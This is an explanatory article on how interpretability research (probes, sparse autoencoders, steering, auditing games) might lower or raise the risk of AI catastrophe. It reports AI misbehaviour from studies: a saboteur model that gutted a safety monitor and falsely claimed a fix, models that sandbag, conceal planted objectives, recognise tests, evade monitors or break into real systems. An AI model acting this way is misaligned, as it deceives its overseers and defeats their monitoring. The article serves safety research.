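# Interpretability research and the probability of catastrophic AI outcomes: when it lowers the risk and when it may raise it

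## What is interpretability research, and how could it change the chance of a catastrophe?

Interpretability research tries to explain an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Its best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to identify the parts and steps of the computation inside a neural network, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and almost every other current AI system. Many interpretability researchers hope their work will make an AI catastrophe less likely. Others doubt it, for two main reasons. Someone who discovers that a model is dangerous may have no way to change it or hold it back, and someone who understands a model better may use the knowledge to build a more powerful one.

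### Why nobody can read a network's goals from its code

An ordinary program does what a programmer wrote. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives the example of a food-delivery app that lets customers tip the driver because someone wrote code for tipping. A language model also has code, but that code mostly multiplies and adds long lists of numbers, and it would look much the same whether the model aimed to help its users or deceive them. The difference would be in the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that no person chose.

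Training sets the weights. The model predicts the next word of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the real word more likely. Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, summed up each adjustment in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin as "Be a bit more like this data point next time". Later rounds of training reward answers that human raters like. Developers choose the data and the scoring, but they never write a goal into the network or specify what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field).

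Scoring the output also doesn't show how the network arrived at it. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical answers may compute them very differently, one by a sound rule and the other by a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. Similarly, a model may behave well because it pursues good ends or because it has recognised a safety test, and the transcript can be the same in both cases. Black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs (including any reasoning it writes out), may not distinguish these cases. White-box methods examine the model's internals.

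What they examine is mostly activations, the numbers that a network computes while it processes an input. The weights stay fixed once training ends; the activations change with every prompt. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of several thousand numbers for each one. The list passes through dozens of layers, and every layer reads it and adds something:

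list after the layer = list before the layer + the layer's contribution

Anyone with full access to the model can record all of these numbers. None of them comes with a label.

### Three tools and one example

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model believes that its current conversation is a test. "Believes" here means that the model's activations differ consistently between tests and real use, and perhaps that this difference affects what the model does. This recognition matters because a model that recognises tests could behave well only in them. Anthropic reported in 2026 that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real usage, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

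A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built about the simplest one possible. They wrote 16 pairs of prompts, with one version telling the model "You are talking to a real user:" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". For each pair, they recorded the activations at the last token and subtracted the evaluator version's from the real-user version's. They then averaged the 16 differences and scaled the result to length one, which gave a direction, *v*. To score a new prompt with activations *a*, they multiplied *a* and *v* entry by entry and added up the products, *a · v*. The higher the score, the more the prompt registers as real use rather than a test.

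As an example with invented numbers, suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (5, 2) over the real-user prompts and (2, 6) over the evaluator prompts. The difference is (3, −4), and scaling it to length one gives *v* = (0.6, −0.8). The real-user average then scores 1.4 and the evaluator average scores −3.6. A new prompt with activations (3, 5) scores −2.2, which is closer to the evaluator average, so the probe classifies it as a test.

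The method worked moderately well in six real models. Heidari and colleagues measured how often a probe ranks a random real-use prompt above a random test prompt. Guessing would score 0.5, and the probe scored above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. However, the correlation across prompts between the probe's score and whether the model openly mentioned a test stayed below 0.19. This may be partly because the models rarely mentioned tests, since at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of it.

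A probe can also respond to the wrong feature. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested their probe on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. It scored 0.82 on the same scale, against about 0.6 for classifiers that used only a prompt's length or its special characters, so it had detected more than surface form. But it also flagged real users' maths questions as tests, apparently because they resemble benchmark questions. Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is present in the model. The model may not use it, as Naseem (2026) notes in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*.

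The second tool does not need the researcher to choose a property in advance. Individual numbers in an activation list rarely stand for one concept each, apparently because networks represent more concepts than they have numbers and so store them as overlapping patterns, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to undo the overlap. It learns a large set of patterns, or features, and re-expresses each activation list as a sum of just a few of them. In the invented example, it might rewrite (3, 5) as

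2.2 × (−0.6, 0.8) + 5.4 × (0.8, 0.6)

with every other feature at zero. Researchers then look up which texts activate each feature most strongly and name it accordingly, often with another AI model doing the naming. Here the first feature might turn out to mean "this looks like a test" and the second "arithmetic".

Amodei reports more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and suspects that even a small model may contain a billion concepts. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* (2025) reports that Anthropic found a feature for "fake or suspicious content" in that model. The feature grew stronger over training and became active when the company staged a series of emails to tempt the model into blackmail. Newer tools translate an activation list into a sentence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1,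 a report on the models' tests published with them, describes a long simulated conversation with a lonely user. Nobody in it mentioned grading, but the tool translated one of the model's internal states as "a reward-model scoring example".

Activation steering, the third tool, changes a model's activations, while the other two only read them. Researchers add a multiple of a direction to the activations as the model runs. In the invented case, adding 3 × *v* to (3, 5) gives (4.8, 2.6), which scores 0.8, so the later layers receive activations that resemble those from a conversation with a real user. In the best-known demonstration, Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

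Steering models along the test direction has real but uneven effects. When Heidari and colleagues pushed four models towards the "evaluator" end, average scores for openly mentioning a test rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, though one model returned empty answers when pushed too hard. Anthropic suppressed three such directions in an early version of Claude Mythos Preview during staged safety tests. The model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more, chiefly by cooperating with users' harmful requests, while deception and power-seeking changed little. Steering worked less well for Nguyen and colleagues, who instructed Llama to do badly on purpose on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Editing along the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the loss, and using the best SAE features recovered about 25%. Adding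 a sentence at the end of the prompt saying that the model was now in real use recovered 83%.

### Two senses of "steering"

Steering in the narrow sense means activation steering, described above. In the broad sense, it means any deliberate change to what a model does or pursues, such as training the model further on new examples, editing its weights, or removing dangerous material from the training data and retraining from scratch.

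Nicholas Kross (2023), in *Why and When Interpretability Work is Dangerous*, holds that a clearer picture of a model's thoughts does harm if it brings no reliable way to steer them. The claim depends on whether "steer" means using one particular laboratory technique or changing a model's aims by any means, including the ordinary training developers already use. Developers who cannot change a dangerous model in either way can still decline to release it, if the people in charge are willing.

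### What counts as a catastrophe

An existential catastrophe would end humanity or permanently take away its power to decide its own future. "Catastrophic" is a wider term that also covers disasters that kill very large numbers of people but leave a civilisation able to recover. One relevant cause is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend (misalignment) and people can no longer correct or stop them. The other is misuse on a vast scale, in which the AI follows someone's instructions to help make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure.

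The risks from misuse and misalignment can change separately, and developers assess them separately. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. In the same document, the company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". A tool that exposes a model's hidden aims would be relevant to the misalignment estimate but might not help with misuse.

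Research lowers the risk if a catastrophe of either kind is less probable than it would have been without the research. Nobody can observe that difference directly, so the argument has to rest on the specific ways the research might change the probability.

### Routes to a lower or a higher risk

Four routes lead towards a lower risk.

- Detection: an inspection reveals a dangerous aim or ability that behavioural tests missed, in time for someone to act on it.
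- Repair: researchers use what they found inside the model to change it, by activation steering or by better-aimed training.
- Better science: developers who understand why models work can design them deliberately instead of by trial and error, a hope of the interpretability pioneer Chris Olah that Evan Hubinger set out in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*.
- Persuasion: a documented case of a deceptive model could move sceptics, rival companies and governments in a way that, as Amodei concedes, theoretical arguments have not.

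Four others lead towards a higher one.

- Faster capabilities: insight into how models work helps developers build stronger ones sooner, which is a capability side effect when the research had safety as its purpose.
- False assurance: an inspection finds nothing, and people place misplaced confidence in a model that is in fact dangerous.
- Damage to monitoring: if developers train a model until the warning signs disappear, the misbehaviour may survive while the model's monitorability, the extent to which its reasoning or internals give misbehaviour away, declines.
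- Misuse of the findings: an attacker who learns how a safeguard works inside a model can use the knowledge to disable it.

Barez and colleagues also list opportunity cost as a risk. Money and researchers that go to interpretability do not go to other safety work, which could matter a lot if that work is better.

### From lists of benefits to doubts about the sign

In early 2022 Nanda, then at Anthropic, collected 19 arguments for interpretability research in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*. They ranged from auditing a finished model before release to "microscope AI", in which people study what a model has learned and never deploy it as an agent. A small discussion group rated the arguments, off the cuff by Nanda's account. The top-rated argument was that seeing why a model misbehaves speeds up all other alignment research (the work of giving AI systems the aims their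 developers intend). Auditing for deception came second, and last was the idea that rival developers might trust each other more by inspecting one another's systems.

All 19 were reasons to expect the research to do good, but the group disagreed about one of them, building interpretability tools into training. Nanda expected the pressure of training to break the tool. Nanda thought inspecting a model after training was more promising, because a model gets no feedback on how its thoughts are represented inside and so has no obvious way to learn to disguise them. Others preferred using the tools during training. They thought a sophisticated deceptive model might evade a later scan, but a tool used during training could steer the process away from deceptive models before a sophisticated one formed.

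Similar lists followed in April, May and July 2022. In the spring of 2023, Nate Soares warned in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* that success could bring large gains in capabilities before it brought safety. On 21 April, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked whether researchers should publish interpretability work at all, and Kross's essay appeared on 28 May. By July, *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* referred to a growing number of researchers who thought the field "not entirely innocuous". In August, a long critique, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, criticized Nanda's list among others. Nanda later acknowledged the criticism but largely agreed with the replies to it.

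When these arguments were made, hardly anyone used interpretability tools to judge a commercial model. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* included evaluations from mechanistic interpretability "for the first time". But Barez and colleagues, whose survey covers methods up to mid-2026, still describe the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer as "largely untested".

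## Can looking inside a model reveal that it is dangerous?

One reason to inspect a model's internals is that a deceptive model can give the same answers as an honest one. Amodei compares behavioural tests for deception to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists, which may turn up something but isn't a method anyone would rely on. Training could produce a tendency to deceive or seek power that no developer intended, but Amodei wrote in 2025 that nobody had solid evidence of a model doing either in a real situation. Inspecting a model's internals might provide that evidence, since a model can presumably control its words more easily than its activations.

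Amodei hopes that developers will eventually be able to give AI models a checkup similar to an MRI scan. They would scan a finished model for tendencies to lie or seek power and for weak points in its safeguards, try to correct any problems with further training, and scan again to see whether the training had worked. The scan could also help prevent misuse. At present, people can discover a jailbreak (a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards) only by chance. If inspectors could see what dangerous knowledge a model contains and how prompts gain access to it, they might be able to block jailbreaks systematically.

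In the essay, Amodei would bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, but he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. On those dates, the scan would come years too late. He describes the situation as a race, and he wants more researchers, disclosure rules and controls on chip exports to China partly to gain a year or two. Anthropic set itself a nearer goal, that by 2027 interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems". A scan could meet that goal and still miss the one problem that a deceptive model has the strongest reason to hide.

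### Objections to relying on internals

Nanda once accepted this argument but argued against it in 2025. Nanda thinks people who make it hold the two kinds of method to different standards. They list the many ways a model could fool a behavioural test, then assume that white-box methods have no failings as deep. But the best tools reproduce a model's activations only approximately, and superposition makes it hard to say what the reproduced part means. A researcher who finds no sign of deception also can't tell whether there was none or the search missed it. It isn't clear that understanding 99% of a model, or even 99.99%, would be enough to rule deception out.

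Nanda expects that, without a breakthrough, neither approach will become highly reliable against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Highly reliable here means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Nanda is not very confident in this forecast, partly because large numbers of AIs doing research might find methods that people have not.

For early systems that are powerful but weaker than later ones, Nanda wants interpretability to be one of several imperfect layers of defence. A layer adds more protection if it catches dangerous models that the others miss. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous models and a probe also misses 20%. If the misses are independent, 4% of dangerous models get past both. If both miss the same models, 20% get past, and the probe adds nothing. Nanda thinks internals can supply a partly independent signal, but would probably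 not put them first. Reading a model's written reasoning looked like an easier gain. Other black-box methods include questioning many copies of a model that can't coordinate their answers, and editing a model's reasoning so that it seems to have concluded it isn't being tested.

Two years earlier, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023) was harsher. It called auditing for deception with interpretability "out of reach" and argued that almost anything people hoped to do with interpretability could be done better without it. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that this is the wrong way to judge basic science, since nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it.

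About a year and a half later, Charbel-Raphaël reviewed the essay and gave each claim a rough probability of having been right. "Out of reach" now seemed a little too strong, and the probability for that claim dropped to between 30% and 70%. SAEs had worked much better than expected, and the essay had been uncharitable about the value of understanding models. The biggest retraction concerned the danger of publishing interpretability research, where Charbel-Raphaël now thought the essay was basically wrong. On detection, Charbel-Raphaël had moved only from "impossible" to "easier by other means". The first major demonstrations of deceptive behaviour in AI had come from prompting models and watching what they did, and Charbel-Raphaël could not name one mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods on a practical task in a realistic model.

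Part of the critique applies to any scan for suspicious features. Knowing about lies, being able to lie, and actually lying are three different conditions. A feature labelled "deception" may become active because the model is summarising a novel about a con man, and a model needs to know about deception to detect fraud.

### What the auditing experiments found

Since 2025, researchers have tested the disagreement directly by planting a problem in a model and asking someone else to find it. Anthropic ran the best-known exercise in March 2025. One team trained a model on invented documents about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The documents claimed that these programs gave higher scores to answers with unnecessary decimal places, film recommendations, chocolate in recipes and dozens of other features. The model learned to write answers that would score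 well by these supposed standards, and to conceal that it was doing so.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read the replies, did not. Amodei reports that some of the successful teams made productive use of interpretability, but the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of white-box methods, because those teams also had the training data. Searching that data for documents about reward models is a very good way to find out that a model has learned about reward models, and it requires no understanding of the network.

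Four teams were too few to show which advantage mattered more. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can replay the game from scratch as often as the researchers like. Under realistic conditions, a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea, and when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were both "key" to winning. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agents, so the rates may overstate the agents' ability.

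Other evidence suggests that the fourth team could have succeeded. When researchers had the original model continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person, rather than chat, 11.4% of the continuations revealed information about the reward-model quirks. The model had learned to conceal the quirks in conversation, but did so less reliably in other kinds of text. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B and trained it harder to resist questioning. Third-person prompts and the other black-box attacks they tried then almost never worked.

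An SAE still found signs of the quirks in the rebuilt model. Among the 20 features most active at a chosen point in its conversations, one became active exactly where the model showed a quirk, whether it was adding decimal places or recommending a film, and also on the invented documents that described the quirks. So the model's internals contained evidence that no longer appeared in what it said. An auditor might not have recognised this evidence, because the researchers knew which quirks to look for and an auditor would not. In the original Llama, the same feature responded mostly to chemistry and other technical text, which would have made its label misleading. Sheshadri and colleagues say they are unsure that finding the feature would have helped.

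*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues) followed in March 2026 with a much larger test. It used 56 models built with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery, secret loyalties and quiet opposition to AI regulation, and trained not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. Each time, it could make up to ten guesses and succeeded if at least one was correct. It succeeded about 37% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and more than 50% of the time with the best tools. These were black-box tools, in which a helper model writes a large and varied batch of prompts and returns all the answers.

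White-box tools did worse on average but sometimes helped a great deal. The best was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations in plain words. In one group of models, the investigator identified the opposition to regulation 88% of the time with an oracle and 0% without it. SAEs helped with the same behaviour in another group, where the most active features on 50 everyday prompts included clusters about AI governance and regulatory frameworks, so the investigator knew where to look. However, the white-box tools helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents about it. Models that had learned it from example conversations were harder to audit with any tool, and a real model might acquire bad behaviour in a similar way, through practice.

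The investigator's mistakes caused part of this shortfall. It often used a helpful tool five or ten times and then went back to ordinary conversation, followed a false lead, or saw the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. A better investigator might get considerably more out of the same tools. These numbers date from early 2026, and agents have improved since, so the numbers probably underestimate what the tools can do now.

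White-box tools also differ a good deal in how well they work. In early 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind compared two of them, SAEs and simple probes, at recognising harmful intent in users' prompts. A probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompt it had not seen in training. A classifier restricted to a single SAE feature did much worse. With about 20 features it could fit the training examples, but it still did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. The team then shifted effort away from SAEs. However, the comparison did not test whether SAEs can find problems nobody had thought to look for, which is their main appeal.

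Probes have had one striking success in detecting deception. Sleeper agents are models that researchers train to behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt, and then to act maliciously. Anthropic found in January 2024 that safety training failed to remove the malicious behaviour, and in April that a simple probe could detect when such a model was about to misbehave. Charbel-Raphaël was surprised at how well this worked but wanted to know whether it would also work on a model that nobody had trained to be harmful. That remains the main doubt about all of these experiments, because a behaviour planted on purpose may be easier to detect than one that arises by accident.

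The test closest to a developer's real practice hardly involved interpretability. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's usual pre-release checks would catch a model that was trying to harm the company. They made three saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and mixed them with two harmless models. One saboteur, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, changed the code so that the monitor looked for nothing, then reported that it had fixed the problem. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts, and a researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to judge them.

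The researcher got all five right, giving each of the three saboteurs more than a 97% chance of being one. The automated agent alone would have caught only one of them. Its notes on individual conversations nearly always flagged the sabotage, but the evidence disappeared when it averaged scores over thousands of transcripts, many of which showed some unrelated bad behaviour. The researcher found the other two by reading the worst-scoring conversations. Treutlein and colleagues describe no use of interpretability in the audit, so the success came from behavioural testing and the researcher's patient reading.

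It was also an easy case, as the researchers stress. They had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and some of the models wrote in their private reasoning that they intended to sabotage the company. Three catches out of three is a small sample. An auditor who catches only half of all saboteurs would catch three in a row one time in eight.

### When the written reasoning is not enough

Black-box auditing owes much of its strength to models that reason in readable text. If a model writes "my actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic" before it answers, an auditor can find the goal without a probe. This depends on the written reasoning matching what the model computes, and Anthropic reported in April 2025 that reasoning models don't always describe their reasoning accurately. Later results are mixed. In October 2025 the company's researchers tried to train models to reason about malicious tasks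 without detection, but failed against a monitor that read both the reasoning and the output. In May 2026 they published evasive transcripts that exploit blind spots in the best monitors, and in July 2026 they published case studies in which leading models from more than one developer sabotaged code and falsified the labels used for monitoring AI.

Outside evaluators often have less text to read than the developer does. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested whether four models would sabotage safety research in a simulated laboratory. They could read the full reasoning of the three Claude models but not that of GPT-5. If models did more of their thinking without writing it down, both developers and outside evaluators would have less evidence in the transcripts. White-box methods would then matter more, even if they didn't improve.

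They may also be getting better. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, made the largest claim of progress in 2026 in his October essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He helped to establish the idea of superposition, and now thinks that he and others misread the evidence. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could explain only about 1.7% of the neurons, the individual units inside each layer, in a language model. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open-weight model, roughly 90% of what the essay calls neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and only 2–4% made no sense yet.

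According to Cammarata, a neuron's seemingly unrelated meanings mostly developed from one another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end of this process would think the neuron detected two unrelated things. Better tools also explain some of the change since 2023. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have stray meanings until the researchers noticed that it was often predicting that the next word would be "boat". If this is right, researchers can study a network directly, without first using an SAE to untangle it, which would remove one of Nanda's objections and much of Charbel-Raphaël's.

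Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how "one job" is defined. Knowing what each neuron responds to is also not enough to find a hidden aim, because it does not show what the neurons will do together in an untested situation. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million of these neurons, so if 2% of them resist explanation, more than 30,000 remain unexplained, and nobody knows whether a dangerous tendency would need that many.

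### Why a clean inspection proves less than an alarm

One transcript in which a model disables its own monitor is enough to show that the model is dangerous, but no single transcript can show that it is safe, partly because misbehavior can be rare. If a model misbehaves in one conversation out of 10,000, an audit of 2,100 conversations has only about a 19% chance of containing an example, yet the model would produce thousands of examples if millions of people used it.

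More testing helps only if the tests resemble the situations that matter, and a model that recognises tests can behave differently during them. White-box tools have a similar problem. Charbel-Raphaël gives the example of an SAE that learns its features from a sleeper agent's ordinary conversations. The trigger never appears in those conversations, so the SAE has no data from which to learn a feature for the behaviour that follows it. The researcher will see nothing dangerous in the feature list and will have no sign that anything is missing.

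A search of complete records can miss things even when the target is easy to define. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had set up the tests incorrectly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts, all those in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. In August it came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. The first search missed the fourth incident because Anthropic was wrong about where to look, even though break-ins leave a record, which a hidden aim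 might not.

Inspectors can also mistake honest models for deceptive ones and clear a deceptive model in the same audit. *Auditing games for sandbagging* describes a contest in which investigators tried to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on a test than they could. The investigators spent 160 person-hours on a first phase with transcripts, prompts and deception probes, and had another 80 for methods that involved training the models. They ended up more than 90% confident that each of the three honest models was sandbagging. They gave one real sandbagger only a 25% chance of being one and called it "the only model that should be deployed", so a developer who took their advice would have released a deceptive model and held back the honest ones.

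False assurance of this kind can make an inspection worse than none. Suppose ten of 100 models are dangerous, and an inspection finds half of the dangerous ones and raises no false alarms. Ninety-five models pass, and five of them are dangerous, so passing lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 5.3%. That is useful information, but the inspection can do harm if the developer treats a pass as proof of safety and relaxes other precautions, for instance by giving the model more freedom to act or watching it less closely.

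How much relaxation does it take to cancel the benefit? Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous, *d* the share of dangerous models that the inspection detects, *h* the chance that a dangerous model causes a catastrophe under normal precautions, and *k* the same chance after a clean inspection has led people to relax. Assume, generously, that the developer withholds every model that fails. Then

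risk without inspection = *p* × *h*

risk with inspection = *p* × (1 − *d*) × *k*

The inspection raises the risk when *k* is more than 1/(1 − *d*) times as large as *h*. If it detects half of dangerous models, it does net harm once relaxed precautions more than double the danger from the ones it misses. If it detects 90%, that danger would have to grow more than tenfold. If it detects nothing, any relaxation raises the risk. The worst combination is therefore a mediocre inspection that people trust greatly, because their trust leads them to relax precautions.

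Nobody has measured *d* for the models that matter here, which are those that arose by accident and have already passed the behavioural tests. All the success rates above come from models in which researchers planted behaviours, and they might be higher or lower than the real figure. People can also trust interpretability more than the evidence justifies. After Anthropic published its work on SAEs, a claim went viral that interpretability was nearly solved and safe models would follow. Charbel-Raphaël cites a report that at least one policy memo then dismissed AI safety advocates on the ground that the problem had gone away. The critique's warning about a false sense of control is one of the parts its author still considers mostly right.

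Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout a model's behaviour as "very unlikely", and gives four reasons: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how the company trained the current models, and the tests of those models. Each reason alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they support a stronger conclusion, as long as they don't share a flaw. One such flaw might be that models recognise when they are being tested. This would weaken the evidence from both the tests of the current models and the company's experience with earlier ones, which it tested in similar ways. The report lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that they may have stronger hidden abilities.

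METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their developers' safety claims, had raised the same worry about Claude Opus 4.6 earlier in the year. METR (2026) warned that the model's awareness of being tested may have weakened Anthropic's assessment, and that because the assessment had missed some misbehaviour, there could be more that nobody had found.

METR reviewed the August report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the company was right to call the risk low. Even so, they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods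 would detect a higher risk. Examples that the company had withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have assumed.

Anthropic has one of the strongest interpretability teams in the world, and it had set a goal for interpretability tools to reliably detect most problems by 2027. With 2027 a few weeks away, Jurkovic and colleagues base their agreement mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. Limited capabilities become a weaker reason for agreement with each more capable model.

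## Does finding a danger help if nobody can remove it?

Finding that a model is dangerous does not make it any safer. Someone still has to change it, withhold it or switch it off. Kross based the 2023 essay on this problem, and concluded that the chance of ruin will tend to rise if researchers who worry about alignment keep moving into interpretability.

### Kross's argument

Kross makes the case in pieces, which fit together roughly like this:

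1. The more powerful an AI system is, the harder it is to align.
2. Interpretability shows people what a system is doing inside, but gives them no reliable way to change what it pursues.
3. So interpretability alone does not make a system of a given power any easier to align.
4. Interpretability can help developers build more powerful systems, or get more out of the ones they have.
5. So interpretability without steering leaves the world with systems that are harder to align, and a catastrophe becomes more likely.

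Kross compares the situation to sitting in a self-driving car that is about to hit a wall, where predicting the angle of impact more accurately does not stop the car.

Kross's essay divides alignment into two problems: steering a powerful system's thinking at all, and deciding which values to steer it towards. Kross thinks interpretability looks essential for steering, because researchers can't get better at steering a system without knowing what it is thinking. The essay's most hopeful example is "Just Retarget the Search", a proposal by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. If a network contains a distinct part that does general-purpose planning, researchers might find that part and rewrite the goal it plans for. But Kross thinks interpretability is unlikely to produce such a method before somebody builds a dangerous system.

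The main support for the fourth premise is a thought experiment about a sealed laboratory whose researchers work only on interpretability. They can read everything the outside world publishes, but they can't release anything they learn. Kross thinks they probably speed up the development of more powerful AI if they can train models about as large as the best commercial ones. If they can only study existing models, they still produce knowledge that would speed up development once the laboratory or a trusted partner used it. They could study toy models instead, but they might learn nothing useful from them, and the newest models are the most likely to be dangerous and deceptive.

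Kross thinks sharing the laboratory's results doesn't help. If the laboratory shares them with a few leading developers, they will probably use them to strengthen their models, whatever they intended. If it publishes them, everyone can do the same. If it shares nothing, it can't help any developer make a model safer, and it has wasted its donors' money.

That last case is a problem for the argument, because knowledge that never leaves a laboratory can't strengthen anyone else's models. A properly sealed laboratory that builds nothing does no harm beyond its cost. Kross also leaves out a laboratory that releases its warnings but keeps its techniques secret. An interpretability team inside an AI company can work roughly like this. It can tell managers that a model seems to have a hidden aim without telling them how to build a better model, although the people building the company's next model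 may work nearby and could learn the team's techniques.

Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. The premises concern how hard a system is to align, but a catastrophe also requires somebody to run the system and keep running it. The argument must therefore also assume that people who learn of a danger and can't steer the model will do nothing else that helps.

Kross tried to check the argument against events. If interpretability were helping, discoveries made with it should sometimes change what developers do. In 2023 Kross knew of no case where a finding from an interpretability tool had led developers to change course on a mainstream model. Capabilities were advancing quickly, but it was hard to tell whether interpretability was contributing. Kross's overall impression was that developers mostly ignored the research or found it of little use, which is "a far cry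 from it being fully-dangerous".

### Reading a motive and changing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI as a threat to human survival, had made a related point a year earlier in "AGI Ruin" (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster. He argued that if researchers could see inside a moderately strong system and found that it was planning to kill us, they still wouldn't know how to build a stronger system without such a plan. And if their company refused to run the system, a less careful rival may build its own and destroy the world a couple of years later.

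The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between read access to an AI's motivations, which lets people tell what the system is trying to achieve, and write access, which lets them control what it tries to achieve. Kross and Yudkowsky both worry about a world with good read access and poor write access.

Current developers can change what a model pursues through training, but only crudely, and they can check the result only by watching how the model behaves. Interpretability could make this training more useful by letting them alternate between scanning a model and training it further, as Amodei hopes. Whether this works depends on why models turn out dangerous.

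### What a detection is worth

A simple formula separates the parts of the disagreement. For a single model,

risk removed = *p* × *c* × *t* × *r*

Here *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous and *c* is the chance that a dangerous model causes a catastrophe. The detection rate, *t*, is the share of dangerous models that an inspection detects. The response rate, *r*, is the fraction by which people reduce the risk from a dangerous model after detecting it.

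With the purely illustrative values *p* = 10%, *c* = 50%, *t* = 60% and *r* = 80%, the chance of a catastrophe without an inspection is 10% × 50%, or 5%. The inspection detects models that account for 3 of those 5 percentage points, and the response removes 80% of the 3 points, or 2.4, which leaves a risk of 2.6%. If *r* is zero, the inspection doesn't lower the risk, even with a detection rate of 100%.

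Kross is right that detection alone removes no risk, but steering is not the only way to raise *r*. In the table, the first three numbers stay fixed and the response varies.

| Response to a detected dangerous model | *r* | Risk removed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 0% | 0 |
| The developer withholds it, but 70% of the time a rival releases one that is just as dangerous | 30% | 0.9 |
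| The developer limits what it can do, which halves the danger | 50% | 1.5 |
| The developer starts again until a model passes, and one training run in ten goes wrong by chance | 96% | 2.9 |
| The developer starts again until a model passes, but the training method goes wrong every time | 0% | 0 |

The last two rows differ only in what the 10% means. Suppose one training run in ten goes wrong by chance. Out of 100 runs, 10 produce dangerous models, and the inspection catches 6. Of the 94 models that pass, 4 are dangerous, so a replacement that passes has about a 4% chance of being dangerous. The developer can therefore replace a model known to be dangerous with one that is probably safe, without knowing how to change a model's motives.

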